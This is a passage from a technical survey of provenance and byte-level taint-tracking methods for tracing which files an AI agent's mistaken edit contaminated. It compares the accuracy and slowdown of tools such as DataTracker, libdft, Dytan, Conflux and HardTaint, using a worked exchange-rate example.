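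The upper-case converter tests the rule for arithmetic. To capitalise a letter, the program adds a constant to its character code, so the capital keeps the small letter's tag. DataTracker linked each copy to its original. The test used only two files, but the rule applies to any number. In the earlier example with 100 files, a tracker following these rules would flag only the copy of the damaged file.

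The most realistic test was an editing session in vim, a widely used text editor:

- The user opened an empty file and read in three others, which contained the words "world", "cruel" and "hello".
- The user moved "hello" to the top, deleted "cruel" and typed "cool".
- The user saved the result as out.txt.

DataTracker linked out.txt to the keyboard input and could show which part of the file the user had typed. It did not link out.txt to the file containing "cruel", although vim had held that text in memory, or to vim's temporary backup file, which had contained the document's text for part of the session.

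Stamatogiannakis and colleagues also tested DataTracker on some simple Python scripts. An interpreter runs Python code, so DataTracker has to follow the interpreter's instructions. It linked the files correctly but got some of the byte ranges wrong. The researchers attribute these errors to control flow, which DataTracker does not track. Agents write a lot of Python, so this result may be more relevant to their typical work than the tests on small compiled programs.

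The tests are good evidence that byte-level tracking removes the false dependencies that come from treating a process as one node. They don't establish an error rate, because they covered only a handful of programs, and the researchers chose several of those to show where existing tools fail.

### Which bytes the agent changed

A tracker also needs a rule for which bytes to tag as the agent's. Editing tools often write many more bytes than they change, so tagging everything the agent's process writes would also tag bytes the agent left unchanged.

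Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a guide for developers, describes commands that Claude models can issue to edit files. With "str_replace", the model gives a passage to find and its replacement. With "create", it supplies the entire content of a file. The developer's application performs the file operations, so what is written to disk depends on that application's code.

*Text Editor*, a page of documentation for Answer.AI's claudette library, includes code for the replacement command. The function reads the whole file, replaces the passage and writes the whole file back. If an agent used it to change the euro rate, the function would write all 4,000 bytes of rates.csv, and a tracker that tagged everything the agent's process wrote would tag the dollar rate too.

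One solution is to run the editing tool under the tracker. The old text would then keep the tags it had when the tool read it from disk, and only the replacement text would carry the tag for data from the model. DataTracker did essentially this when it identified the word typed in vim. However, the claudette function is written in Python, and DataTracker got some byte ranges wrong with Python.

Even perfect tracking of the tool can't isolate the change if the agent uses "create", because the model then supplies all 4,000 bytes, including the 3,992 that repeat what was already there. Finding the change requires comparing the new file with a saved copy of the previous version.

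The agent swapped a zero and an eight, so only two characters differ between 1.084200 and 1.804200. Tagging just those two bytes would still flag invoice_eur, because the program calculates the rate from all seven digits. But if the agent had added a digit, everything after it would have moved by one place, and a comparison by position would mark most of the rest of the file as changed. For a table like rates.csv, it probably makes most sense to compare field by field and tag the whole field, in this case the 8 bytes of the euro rate.

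If the agent deleted something, no comparison can find bytes to tag. For example, if the agent had removed the euro row and the program had left the euro customers off the invoice, the tracker would have had no tagged bytes to follow.

### Results for the exchange rate

libdft and DataTracker follow only data flow. If a tracker like these tags all of rates.csv as the agent's, it flags both invoices, because both contain amounts calculated from rates in that file. If it tags only the 8 bytes of the euro rate, it flags only invoice_eur.

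| Method | Files flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-file graph | invoice_eur, invoice_usd, labels.txt, status.txt | 2/4 = 50% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Byte-level tracking, whole file tagged | invoice_eur, invoice_usd | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Byte-level tracking, 8 bytes tagged | invoice_eur | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |

With the whole file tagged, byte-level tracking has the same precision as the process-file graph on this example but half the recall. It removes the false dependency for labels.txt but also the true one for status.txt. The higher precision in the last row requires someone to have worked out which bytes the agent changed.

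If the program keeps running, the process-file graph flags audit.log in the next round, but byte-level tracking doesn't, because the new log entry contains nothing calculated from a rate. If someone corrects rates.csv and removes the agent's tag from the euro field, the program's next read replaces the old bytes in memory along with their tags. Later euro invoices then don't carry the tag unless the program still uses a stored copy of the wrong rate, in which case the tracker correctly flags them.

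Taint tracking misses status.txt with either choice of source, because the word "high" is an untagged constant and the euro rate influenced it only through control flow.

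## Where byte-level tracking gives wrong answers

An agent's mistake can change an output without leaving any tagged bytes in it, as happened with status.txt. A tracker with broader rules catches more of these effects, but it also tends to tag outputs that the mistake didn't change.

### Effects that leave no tagged bytes

The report program picks the word for status.txt at a branch, a point where a condition decides which instructions run next. *Dynamic Taint Tracking in Managed Runtimes* (Livshits, 2012) gives formal rules for a typical data-flow tracker. Under its rule for "if", the condition has a tag, but the tag doesn't affect the instructions that the condition selects.

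This gap is wider when an agent writes code or settings rather than figures. Suppose an agent edits a Python script and types ">" instead of "<". Stamatogiannakis and colleagues note that taint tracking treats a script as data, so the wrong character would have a tag. But the interpreter uses the character only to decide which of its own instructions to run. Every file the script writes could be wrong, and a data-flow tracker might link none of them to the character.

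When an agent deletes data, no bytes remain to tag, so even a tracker that handles branches can miss the effects. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's row from customers.csv, and labels.txt then lacks that customer's label. Tagging all of customers.csv would flag labels.txt, but also every other output that uses any customer's data. An investigator who has a copy of the old file could instead tag the deleted row in the copy and run the program on that copy. Any output that carries the row's tag in that run has lost something in the real one. This requires a second run under similar conditions, which isn't always possible.

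A search that finds nothing leaves no bytes either, which is why DataTracker missed the output's dependence on the two fables without a lion. DataTracker would be right to report no link if the agent had only misspelt "fox" in one of those fables, because the search result would be the same. But if the agent had removed the fable's only lion, DataTracker would miss a contaminated output. Office work involves many searches like this. If an agent marked an unpaid bill as paid, a program that lists unpaid bills would leave it out, and the list would contain nothing from the incorrect record.

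The tracker also misses some dependencies simply because it has no rule for an instruction. libdft ignores the processor's floating-point and SSE registers. Programs use SSE registers to calculate with several numbers at once and often to copy blocks of memory, so even a plain copy can lose its tags. Kemerlis and colleagues left these registers out for simplicity and say that supporting them would only require more room for register tags, though it would presumably also require rules for the instructions that use them.

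On the processors that libdft supports, a program can use the second-lowest byte of the register EAX separately, under the name AH. A tracker that treats AH and EAX as unrelated will lose tags when the program writes to one and reads the other. Yan and Yin point out in *SoK* that developers of earlier trackers wrote their rules by hand, without proving that the rules neither miss tags nor add false ones. They add that a developer could implement even perfect rules incorrectly.

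### Tags that follow branches

A tracker can recover status.txt if it passes on the tags of conditions. Clause, Li and Orso, in *Dytan* (2007), describe a tracker that does this in three steps:

- When the program reaches a branch, the tracker adds the tags of the branch's condition to a list.
- While the list contains any tags, every value the program writes receives them, in addition to the tags of the data that went into it.
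- When the program reaches the point where the possible paths rejoin, the tracker takes the branch's tags off the list.

If T(x) is the set of tags on x, and S is the set of branches on the list, the result of an instruction with inputs x₁ to xₖ receives

T(result) = T(x₁) ∪ … ∪ T(xₖ) ∪ ⋃ T(b) for all b in S

The rejoining point is the first instruction after the branch that every path to the end of the function passes through. Dytan computes it from the program's code before the program runs.

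Suppose the tracker tags only the 8 bytes of the euro rate. When the program compares the rate with the limit, the tracker adds the rate's tags to the list. The program then copies the word "high" into its output, and the tracker applies those tags to each letter. The paths rejoin immediately afterwards, and the tracker removes the tags from the list. It flags only two files, invoice_eur because of data flow and status.txt because of control flow, so precision and recall are both 2/2.

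Cheney and colleagues' rule for "if" in database queries works in much the same way, but an "if" in a query always returns a value, while a branch in an ordinary program may do nothing. In one of Clause and colleagues' examples, a program sets x to 2 and then changes it to 1 if a is greater than 10. If a is 2, the program skips the change. No instruction writes to x while a's tags are on the list, so x stays untagged even though it would have changed if a were greater than 10.

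Dytan treats the empty branch as if it contained the instruction x = x, which leaves the value unchanged but gives it the tags. It does this only for memory locations that it can identify before the program runs. This wouldn't help if the report program skipped writing status.txt, because the old file on disk would remain as it was. It is also of limited use for the fables, where the tracker would have to tag something other than the missing line, such as the length of the output so far.

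### When a check governs everything after it

The tracker's exact answer for the exchange rate depends on how the program's code is arranged. Suppose the report program stops with an error if the euro rate is not a positive number, and this check comes near the top of the function that writes all four files. If the check fails, the program goes straight to the end of the function, so the two paths rejoin only there. The euro rate's tags therefore stay on the list for the rest of the function, and everything the program writes in it after the check receives them. The tracker flags invoice_eur, invoice_usd, labels.txt and status.txt, the same four files as the process-file graph, and precision falls to 2/4.

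These tags reflect a real dependence, since the program would not have written any of the four files if the rate had been zero. But the agent's 1.804200 passed the check, as the correct 1.084200 would have, so the check made no difference to what this write changed.

*A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) gives an example of the same problem within a single piece of text. A function turns plus signs into spaces and stops with an error if the input already contains a space. The input is "Hello+World", with each character tagged with its position from 0 to 10. The space in the output should carry tag 5 because it replaces the plus sign at position 5, but every letter of "World" also gets tag 5. This happens even if the tracker follows only the branch for plus signs, because the possible error exit moves the point where the branches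 rejoin to the end of the function.

### Table lookups and addresses

A similar choice arises when a program uses tagged data to calculate which memory address to read. Suppose the report program prints each digit of an invoice amount by looking it up in a table of the characters "0123456789". The digit is tagged, but the character comes from the table, which is untagged. libdft copies the character's tags and ignores the digit's, so it would miss invoice_eur, even though every amount on the invoice comes from the wrong rate. The earlier result for invoice_eur therefore assumes that the program calculates its characters instead of looking them up.

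Dytan passes on the tags of any register that the program uses to calculate an address. That would recover invoice_eur. It could also be necessary for status.txt, because a program may store only the address of "normal" or "high" at the branch and copy the letters after the paths have rejoined. The address then has the euro rate's tags, but the letters receive them only if the tracker passes tags from an address to the data at that address.

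Address tags can also be false. Hough and Bell point out that if a table has the same value in every position, the value read doesn't depend on the position. A more common problem is a position counter that picks up tags as the program works through a file. In another of their examples, a function decodes "%48%69%21" into "Hi!". Each time it finds a percent sign, it moves its counter forward two extra places, so the counter receives the percent sign's tag. The exclamation mark should carry only tags 6, 7 and 8, for the three characters that encode it, but it also gets tags 0 and 3 from the two earlier percent signs.

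The same could happen with rates.csv. If the report program reads each rate from a fixed position, the euro rate's tags stay with the euro rate. If it searches for commas, its counter picks up the euro field's tags and passes them to every later row. If the dollar rate is in one of those rows, the tracker flags invoice_usd, and precision drops to 2/3. The dependence is again real, because a stray comma in the euro field would have shifted the later rows, but the agent's error was to transpose two digits, which moved no commas.

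Security researchers have debated the use of address tags, which they call pointer tainting because a pointer is an address stored as a value. In *Pointless Tainting?* (2009), Slowinska and Bos argue that the technique itself creates the conditions for false positives, because anything a program reads through a tagged pointer also receives the tag, including any further pointers. They examined several ways to limit this spread and found that most were impractical or weakened the detection of attacks. They concluded that pointer tainting is fundamentally unsuitable for automatically detecting malware that steals private data, such as programs that record keystrokes, but that it may have some value in detecting attacks that corrupt memory, though not on the widely used x86 processors.

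The rebuttal, *Tainting is not pointless* (2010), argues that many of these objections apply only to malware analysis, not to protecting memory from corruption. Slowinska and Bos (2010) replied with *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless*, whose subtitle, "But We All See the Point of Tainting", limits the complaint to pointer tainting. Tracing an agent's mistake seems closer to malware analysis, where the investigator needs to know everywhere the data went, so the rebuttal does little to answer the objections for this use.

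### How many tags the broader rules add

Clause and colleagues measured the effect of these rules on two real programs. They tagged everything the Firefox browser received from the network while it loaded one page or three, and everything the compression program gzip read from a large file. They counted the tagged bytes in memory at the end of each run and averaged the counts over ten runs. With control flow and address registers both included, Dytan tagged 1.2 MB for one page, 2.6 MB for three pages and 2.2 KB for gzip.

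Ignoring control flow reduced these amounts by 20% to almost 45%. Ignoring address registers as well brought the total reduction to between about 40% and more than 60%. Clause and colleagues describe the difference as lost information. Kemerlis and colleagues cite Dytan for the opposite concern, that following control flow often causes an "explosion" of tagged data and incorrect dependencies. The study compares each setting with the one that tags the most, and nobody checked which of the extra tags were right, so the byte counts can't resolve this disagreement. They do show that the choice of rules greatly affects how much data is tagged.

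Results from other tools suggest that many of the extra tags are of little use. Attariyan and Flinn built a tool to find the cause of configuration errors. Hough and Bell recount that when the pair tried a strict definition of control flow, the tool attributed errors to "almost all configuration values". Clause and Orso later built Penumbra to find the inputs relevant to a program's failure. With control flow included, it marked almost all of one program's roughly 15 million inputs.

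Hough and Bell repeated the Penumbra experiment on failures in five Java projects, including a database and a JavaScript compiler. Data-flow tracking marked only one input character across all five, while following every branch marked nearly every character, so neither result would help a developer find the cause of a failure.

### Following only some branches

A compromise is to follow only the branches that seem likely to carry important information. *DTA++* (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) does this in two stages. According to Stamatogiannakis and colleagues, it first analyses the program offline to find places where ignoring control flow loses tags. According to Hough and Bell, it selects paths that only one input value can reach, using symbolic execution, which works out which inputs lead to each path. During tracking, it spreads tags only from the selected branches.

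This approach suits a program that converts text character by character, because each input character leads to its own piece of output. But it would miss status.txt. About 8.5 million of the ten million possible seven-digit rates lead to "high", so a tracker that follows a branch only when a single input value leads to it would skip this one.

Bao and colleagues propose the simpler criterion of following only equality checks, such as whether a character is a plus sign. Hough and Bell's method, Conflux, also starts from equality checks but passes their tags only to instructions that cannot run unless the check succeeds. That removes the unwanted tags from "World". Conflux also leaves out some assignments inside loops, such as advancing a position counter, because another iteration could have made the same change. All of these criteria would skip the comparison between the euro rate and its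 limit.

The results for the exchange rate, with only the 8 wrong bytes tagged and each rate at a fixed position, are as follows.

| Branches that the tracker follows | Files flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | invoice_eur | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| All | invoice_eur, status.txt | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| All, in a program that exits early on an invalid rate | invoice_eur, invoice_usd, labels.txt, status.txt | 2/4 | 2/2 |
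| Only those that DTA++, Bao and colleagues' criterion or Conflux would select | invoice_eur | 1/1 | 1/2 |

Measuring accuracy on real programs is difficult because someone must first work out which tags are correct. Rerunning a program with different inputs can test only a sample of them, and one changed character may shift all the text that follows. Hough and Bell avoided this by choosing functions that encode or decode text, such as those that prepare web addresses. Each output character should carry the tags of the input characters that it represents. They ran 48 tests with inputs of eight units each. Adding up their counts for all the tests gives these totals:

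| Branches that the tracker follows | Correct tags | False tags | Missed tags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 754 | 0 | 650 | 100% | 54% |
| All | 1,404 | 9,436 | 0 | 13% | 100% |
| Equality checks | 1,272 | 2,339 | 132 | 35% | 91% |
| Conflux's selection | 1,164 | 96 | 240 | 92% | 83% |

When a tracker followed every branch, most output characters received the tags of all eight inputs, although only one tag was correct. This explains the precision of about one in eight and implies that precision would fall with longer inputs. Hough and Bell tested inputs of up to 1,024 units and found that accuracy fell towards zero in 45 of 48 tests. With Conflux, accuracy stayed constant in all but two.

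These are the most informative figures here because they compare tags with a known answer. However, the two scores of 100% come from how Hough and Bell selected the tests, since they accepted a function only if ignoring branches produced no false tags and following all of them missed none. They also asked which input characters an output character represents, which is closer to derivation than to contamination, so a method can do well by that standard and still miss status.txt.

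### Claims of few false positives

Supporters of byte-level tracking often present it as nearly free of false dependencies. *Program-object Level Data Flow Analysis with Applications* describes it as "free from dependence explosion", and Stamatogiannakis and colleagues claim "minimal amounts of noise" for DataTracker. Both papers compare byte-level tracking with methods that treat a whole process as one unit. The claim is well supported for that comparison, since a data-flow tracker does separate labels.txt from rates.csv and each capitalised file from the other 99.

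But the claim is about precision, not recall. It also applies to trackers that ignore branches and addresses, which are the ones that miss status.txt. If a tool adds rules to find such files, we can't assume it has the same false-positive rate as a tool without those rules.

Data flow also produces some false dependencies. Hough and Bell mention caches, where a program keeps a result for later use, and bit-packing, where it stores several small values in one byte. If a byte holds eight yes-or-no settings and the agent changes one, a byte-level tag covers all eight.

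Using a value is also different from being changed by it. Non-interference is a security property of two runs with different secret inputs. Livshits says that taint tracking checks an easier property of a single run. *Implicit Flows*, by King, Hicks and colleagues, likewise describes non-interference as stronger than what practical tools such as Perl's taint mode enforce. Contamination also depends on comparing two runs, one with the agent's write and one without it.

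Rounding can produce a false dependency. If the agent had entered 1.084201 instead of 1.084200, a balance of 200 would still appear on the invoice as 216.84. If the other amounts were also unchanged after rounding, a data-flow tracker would flag invoice_eur even though it was correct, and precision would be 0/1. A tracker that followed every branch would also flag status.txt, even though that file would correctly read "normal", and precision would be 0/2.

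## How much each kind of tracking slows programs down

Byte-level tracking usually slows a program far more than process-file recording does, although the difference varies a great deal with the program and the design of the tool. A process-file recorder adds work only when the program makes a system call, and a program may run millions of instructions between two calls. A byte-level tracker adds work to nearly every instruction that moves or combines data.

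Researchers usually report the slowdown, which is the running time with tracking divided by the running time without it. Some papers report only the overhead, which is the extra time as a percentage. Agent-Warden's highest overhead, 3.5%, is a slowdown of 1.035x. Slowdowns from byte-level trackers have ranged from about 1.1x to several thousand.

### Where the time and memory go

When a program adds a number in memory to a register, libdft with one-bit tags must locate the number's tags in shadow memory, load them, shift the right bits into position, remove the others and combine the rest with the register's tags. This adds at least five instructions to the original one. Eight-bit tags need less shifting because each fills a whole byte. Kemerlis and colleagues found that MySQL, a database server, ran almost 6% faster with eight-bit tags, even though they take up eight times as much memory.

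The added instructions also need registers, and the processor has only a few. If the program is using all of them, Pin has to "spill" one by saving its contents to memory before the tag update and restoring them afterwards. Some tag updates also change the processor's flags, which are bits that record, for example, whether the last result was zero. The program's next branch may depend on these flags, so Pin has to save and restore them around those updates, using slow instructions.

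Pin can place a short tag update directly in the program's code. If the update contains a branch or is longer than about 20 instructions, Pin inserts a function call instead, which adds time whenever that code runs. Kemerlis and colleagues therefore wrote their updates without branches. This and a faster way of finding each thread's register tags together cut running time by about 30% on a set of processor-heavy benchmarks.

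Many of the updates are also unnecessary. *A General Approach for Efficiently Accelerating Software-based Dynamic Data Flow Tracking* (Jee, Portokalidis and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a program that copies a value from one list to another through a temporary variable. Because the tracker handles one instruction at a time, it copies the tag to the temporary variable and then to the second list, when one copy from list to list would do.

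Pin slows a program even without tracking, because it has to translate the program's code. Kemerlis and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 1.17x for Pin alone on small utilities. *Unveiling Dynamic Binary Instrumentation Techniques* (2025) reports up to 12 times the native running time for tools such as Pin, even when they add nothing to the program.

Detailed tags take longer to update. Combining two one-bit tags takes a single "or" operation, but combining two DataTracker tags means merging two sets of file positions. In the exchange-rate example, every digit of a euro amount carries seven positions. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues found the standard C++ set so inefficient that they replaced it for their speed tests. They describe tracking every input byte individually at a reasonable speed as an open problem.

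Eight-bit tags take up about as much memory as the program itself, although libdft saves some of this by using one blank page of tags for all memory the program can't change. A simple table of one-bit tags would need 32 TB of address space on a 64-bit machine, so trackers for these machines need more complicated lookups.

Shadow memory slows a program down as well as taking up space. The processor keeps a small cache of recent address translations, and constant switching between the program's data and its tags pushes useful entries out. Pin also uses memory to store its copies of translated code.

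### libdft, Dytan and Minemu

Kemerlis and colleagues measured libdft in 2012 on several kinds of program. The average slowdowns were:

| Workload | Pin alone | libdft, one-bit tags | libdft, eight-bit tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four utilities: tar, gzip, bzip2 and scp | 1.17x | 3.65x | 3.72x |
| MySQL's own benchmarks | 1.64x | 3.55x | 3.36x |
| Loading four websites in Firefox | 1.68x | 8.16x | 7.06x |
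| JavaScript tests in Firefox | 3.2x | 14.52x | 13.9x |

Slowdowns for the utilities ranged from 1.14x for tar, which spends most of its time reading and writing files, to 6.03x for bzip2, which spends most of its time calculating. Tracking slows a program less when the program spends much of its time waiting for a disk or a network. On a 100-megabit network, the Apache web server slowed down by 1.25x for 1 KB files and hardly at all for files larger than 10 KB. With encryption, which gave the processor more work, and a network ten times as fast, the slowdown was 1.24x even for 1 MB files. The largest slowdown for a server was 4.83x, in a MySQL test that inserts and sorts rows.

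The JavaScript result is probably the most relevant to agents. Firefox's JavaScript engine translates scripts into machine code as they run, and Pin then has to translate that code again. Kemerlis and colleagues expect large slowdowns whenever a tool instruments an interpreting runtime of this kind. The figures for small compiled utilities may therefore understate the slowdown for agents' Python scripts.

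Dytan, the earlier tracker that can also follow branches, was slower. Kemerlis and colleagues cite a 30x slowdown for gzip compression when tracking data flow alone. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *podft*, later ran a version of Dytan on a set of benchmarks and servers and measured an average slowdown of 2,101x. The results don't conflict, since the programs, the version and perhaps the settings differed, but they show that a single figure is a poor guide to a tool's slowdown.

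Bosman, Slowinska and Bos (2011), in *Minemu*, asked whether byte-level tracking has to be slow or whether researchers had simply built it on unsuitable foundations. They wrote a new emulator designed for tracking, with three main features:

- It places each byte's tag at a fixed distance from the byte itself, so finding the tag takes almost no calculation.
- It keeps the tags of the general registers in SSE registers, which avoids most of the spilling.
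- It translates large stretches of code at once and keeps the results.

Minemu added only one to three instructions for each original one. Its slowdown averaged 2.4x on SPECint 2006, a suite of processor-heavy programs, and 1.6x on gzip. This suggests that much of earlier tools' slowness came from their implementation.

But Minemu achieves its speed by supporting only 32-bit programs that don't use SSE registers themselves, and by using a byte of shadow memory for every byte of the program's memory. Compilers for 64-bit processors use SSE registers freely, so the design can't be applied directly to most current software. Bosman and colleagues outline a 64-bit version that would use newer, wider registers, with some swapping.

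### Three recorders on one machine

Stamatogiannakis and colleagues' 2016 comparison puts a system-call recorder and a byte-level tracker on the same machine. They used UnixBench, a suite that measures basic operations such as copying files and starting processes, to test three tools:

- strace, a standard Linux tool that logs a program's system calls from outside the program
- LLVMTrace, which adds logging to the start and end of each function when a compiler builds the program
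- DataTracker, with one bit per file in each tag instead of a set of file positions

| UnixBench test | strace | LLVMTrace | DataTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a file, 256 bytes at a time | 36.4x | 1.3x | 33.1x |
| Copy a file, 1,024 bytes at a time | 26.8x | 0.9x | 45.5x |
| Copy a file, 4,096 bytes at a time | 17.5x | 0.9x | 80.3x |
| Send data through a pipe | 59.2x | 1.1x | 29.4x |
| Make a minimal system call | 135.9x | 1.6x | 63.6x |
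| Create a process and wait for it to end | 2.3x | 5,376x | 617x |
| Run a shell script that processes a file | 3.1x | 1.7x | 1,468x |

With 4,096-byte buffers, the untracked program copied 885,101 KB per second. It managed 50,492 KB with strace and 11,026 KB with DataTracker. The two tools spend this extra time differently, which becomes clear if we convert the copying rates into microseconds per buffer:

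| Buffer size | Untracked | strace | DataTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bytes | 2.1 | 75.7 | 69.0 |
| 1,024 bytes | 2.8 | 76.1 | 129.2 |
| 4,096 bytes | 4.5 | 79.2 | 362.8 |

Copying a buffer takes one read and one write. With strace, this pair of calls takes about the same time whatever the buffer size, because strace stops the program twice for each system call and doesn't look at the individual bytes. DataTracker's time grows with the number of bytes. For a buffer of n bytes, its three results fit this formula closely:

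time in microseconds ≈ 49 + 0.077n

By this estimate, DataTracker copies files faster than strace with buffers smaller than about 350 bytes, and more slowly with larger ones. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues report rates showing that larger buffers help DataTracker, but less than they help the untracked program. Going from 256 to 4,096 bytes made copying three times as fast with DataTracker, and more than seven times as fast without tracking. The researchers nonetheless say that larger buffers bring DataTracker no benefit, because it has to update the tags of every memory location separately.

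On the pipe, strace was slower than DataTracker although it records much less. The slowdown therefore depends on where the tool intercepts the program and how finely it tracks the data. Recorders inside the kernel log the same kind of events as strace without stopping the program from outside. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues cite overheads below 4% for two of them, though one measurement left out the overhead of storing the log and the other kept its database in memory. So strace's slowdowns don't show that recording process-file graphs is slow in general.

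LLVMTrace was the fastest in most tests. In two of them, the program ran faster with LLVMTrace than without tracking, possibly because a different compiler had built the LLVMTrace version. However, LLVMTrace slowed process creation by a factor of 5,376, which the paper doesn't explain. It also needs the source code and records only the data that functions receive and return, so it misses data that they share through memory.

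The script test may matter most for agents. One run took about 16 milliseconds untracked, 49 milliseconds with strace and 23 seconds with DataTracker. Pin probably has to start up and translate code again for each short-lived program the script calls, and it would have to do the same for an agent's helper processes. Once DataTracker is running, copying a 4,000-byte file such as rates.csv in one go would add only about a third of a millisecond.

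UnixBench is a hard test for strace because it makes system calls almost constantly. Strace would barely slow a program that calculates for minutes between calls, while DataTracker would slow every calculation. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues warn that UnixBench isn't varied enough for a full evaluation.

The simplified tags also make DataTracker look faster. With one bit per file, it couldn't distinguish the euro invoice from the dollar invoice, and the version that records file positions would be even slower.

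### Ways to cut the cost

Jee and colleagues speed up taint tracking by separating the tag updates from the rest of the program and optimising them as a compiler would, removing those that can't affect the result. In their worked example, this reduces five updates to three. The method made tracking in libdft 1.72 times as fast on average and 2.23 times as fast at best.

Another approach skips the parts of a program that can't touch tagged data. SelectiveTaint, a 2021 tool by Chen, Lin and Zhang, analyses the code before it runs and adds tag updates only where tagged data might appear. Tian and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 27.1x on ten SPEC 2006 programs, compared with 39.1x when the same system updated tags at every instruction. The saving is limited because the analysis has to keep tag updates for any instruction it can't rule out. *HardTaint* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024)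 reports that about 70% of instructions remained.

When a program reaches a frequently used block of code, Tian and colleagues' own tool, podft, checks whether any data the block depends on has a tag. If none does, podft skips the block's tag updates. It averaged a 12.5x slowdown on the same ten programs, although SelectiveTaint was faster on two of them.

These savings probably shrink if the tracker tags everything the program reads so that an investigator can ask questions later, because more of the code then handles tagged data. libdft and Minemu, by contrast, take the same time however much data is tagged.

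*Sdft* (Kan, Sun and colleagues, 2021) speeds up the tracking of library functions, the ready-made routines that many programs share. For a function that copies memory, the tracker can apply a rule that the destination receives the source's tags, instead of following every instruction. Sdft derives such rules automatically for 98 functions of the standard C library and adds them to libdft64, a 64-bit version of libdft, making tracking 1.58 times as fast on average. The paper's running times imply slowdowns of about 4.4x to 54x for libdft64 and 3.1x to 44x for Sdft, across eight programs that include MySQL, Firefox and bzip2.

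The 64-bit figures are much higher than those from 2012. For bzip2, libdft64's slowdown was about 35x, compared with 6.03x at worst for the original libdft. Kan and colleagues attribute the difference to the more complicated tag operations that 64-bit systems require.

The shortcut also changes which dependencies the tracker finds. The function that measures a text's length works by counting, so libdft64 loses the tag, while the rule in Sdft can include control flow and keep it. But if a program passes a whole table to a function and only one entry has a tag, the rule may spread that tag to the entire result. Processing all the exchange rates in one such call could make invoice_usd look contaminated.

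A compiler can also insert the tracking when it builds the program. Jee and colleagues give typical slowdowns of 1.5x to 3x for this method, compared with 3x to 100x for tools that work on already compiled programs. The compiler can remove redundant tracking updates as it optimizes the rest of the program, but it needs the source code.

Rewriting a compiled program before it runs avoids both that requirement and Pin's repeated translation. *Exploiting Control-flow Enforcement Technology for Sound and Precise Static Binary Disassembly* (2025) reports that this method made a tool that logs memory accesses ten times faster, with memory use close to that of the original program. That tool doesn't track tags, so the gain for a tracker could differ.

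For interpreted languages, the tracker can run inside the interpreter. *Mystra* (2026) does this for JavaScript and reports an average slowdown of 1.85x across 20 software packages. Tools that rewrite the scripts' source code took 22.7 to 27.5 times as long on the same packages, and the rewriting alone, without any tracking, accounted for 15.6x. Part of *Mystra*'s 1.85x comes from restricting which of the JavaScript engine's compilers can run, and the tracking itself adds about 1.44x.

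A similar tracker inside a Python interpreter would suit agents' scripts. It would follow the script's values rather than the interpreter's own instructions, but it would stop tracking data once a script passed it to a program outside the interpreter.

Moving the tracking to another machine reduces the slowdown most. Zhang and colleagues' HardTaint uses Intel Processor Trace, which records which way a program branches with very little slowdown. Tracking also requires the memory addresses the program used, so HardTaint adds instructions that record some register values and works out the others from the program's code. A second machine receives the trace over a fast network and updates the tags.

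HardTaint added an average of 9% to the running time of 21 programs, from 1% for scp to 21% for a program that plays Go. A simpler version that recorded all the relevant values added 80% and lost so much data that it couldn't track reliably. A second machine produced the results using up to 64 threads, and they were ready an average of 0.58 seconds after the trace ended.

The 9% covers only the machine that runs the program, so it understates the total computation. Each program also needs an analysis beforehand, which took about 7.5 hours for MySQL. This is less of an obstacle for agents, since a Python interpreter would need the analysis only once, however many scripts an agent wrote. But the trace grew by about 1 GB per second, which would add up to around 90 TB in a day. Keeping that much data for weeks in case someone found an error would rarely be practical.

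### Which figures can be compared

Slowdowns reported in different papers are a poor guide to which tool is faster, as the results for SelectiveTaint show. On the same ten SPEC 2006 programs, Tian and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 27.1x, while the results in Zhang and colleagues' paper average about 9.8x. The difference must come from the machines, the inputs or the settings.

| Tool | Workload | Tag type | Slowdown | Study |
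|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minemu | SPECint 2006 | tainted or not, stored in one byte | 2.4x | Bosman and colleagues, 2011 |
| libdft | tar, gzip, bzip2, scp | one bit | 3.65x | Kemerlis and colleagues, 2012 |
| strace | copying with 4,096-byte buffers | none; logs system calls | 17.5x | Stamatogiannakis and colleagues, 2016 |
| DataTracker | copying with 4,096-byte buffers | one bit per file | 80.3x | Stamatogiannakis and colleagues, 2016 |
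| libdft64 | eight programs | one tag per byte | 4.4x to 54x | Kan and colleagues, 2021 |
| Sdft | the same eight programs | one tag per byte | 3.1x to 44x | Kan and colleagues, 2021 |
| SelectiveTaint | ten SPEC 2006 programs | tainted or not | 27.1x | Tian and colleagues, 2023 |
| podft | the same ten programs | tainted or not | 12.5x | Tian and colleagues, 2023 |
| SelectiveTaint | 17 utilities, servers and SPEC programs | tainted or not | 6.5x | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 |
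| HardTaint | the same 17 programs | tainted or not | 1.08x, plus a second machine | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 |
| Source rewriting | 20 JavaScript packages | tags on JavaScript objects | 22.7x to 27.5x | *Mystra*, 2026 |
| Mystra | the same 20 packages | tags on JavaScript objects | 1.85x | *Mystra*, 2026 |
| Agent-Warden | synthetic file and process operations | one bit per process or file | up to 1.035x | Cui and colleagues, 2026 |

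Rows from the same study can be compared because the tools ran the same workload. HardTaint's figure is 1.08x here rather than 1.09x because the table leaves out four programs that SelectiveTaint couldn't process. Minemu, libdft and Agent-Warden are each the only row from their study. Minemu's 2.4x and podft's 12.5x both come from SPEC 2006 programs, but Tian and colleagues ran podft on the suite's short test inputs. Without tracking, some of these runs finish in under a second, so Pin's startup time makes up more of the measured slowdown.

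## Methods between the whole process and the single byte

Process-file graphs add little overhead but flag nearly everything a process writes, while byte-level tracking is more selective but often slows programs several-fold. Some methods instead track units smaller than a process but larger than a byte, such as the handling of one request or a single variable. Another method runs the program twice and compares the outputs.

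### Dividing a process into execution units

Many long-running programs spend most of their time in a loop that receives a request, handles it and waits for the next. In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu examined 94 long-running Linux programs, from web servers to text editors, and found this kind of loop in all of them. Their tool, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as an execution unit. It links an output only to inputs that the same unit read earlier and to other units that passed data to that unit.

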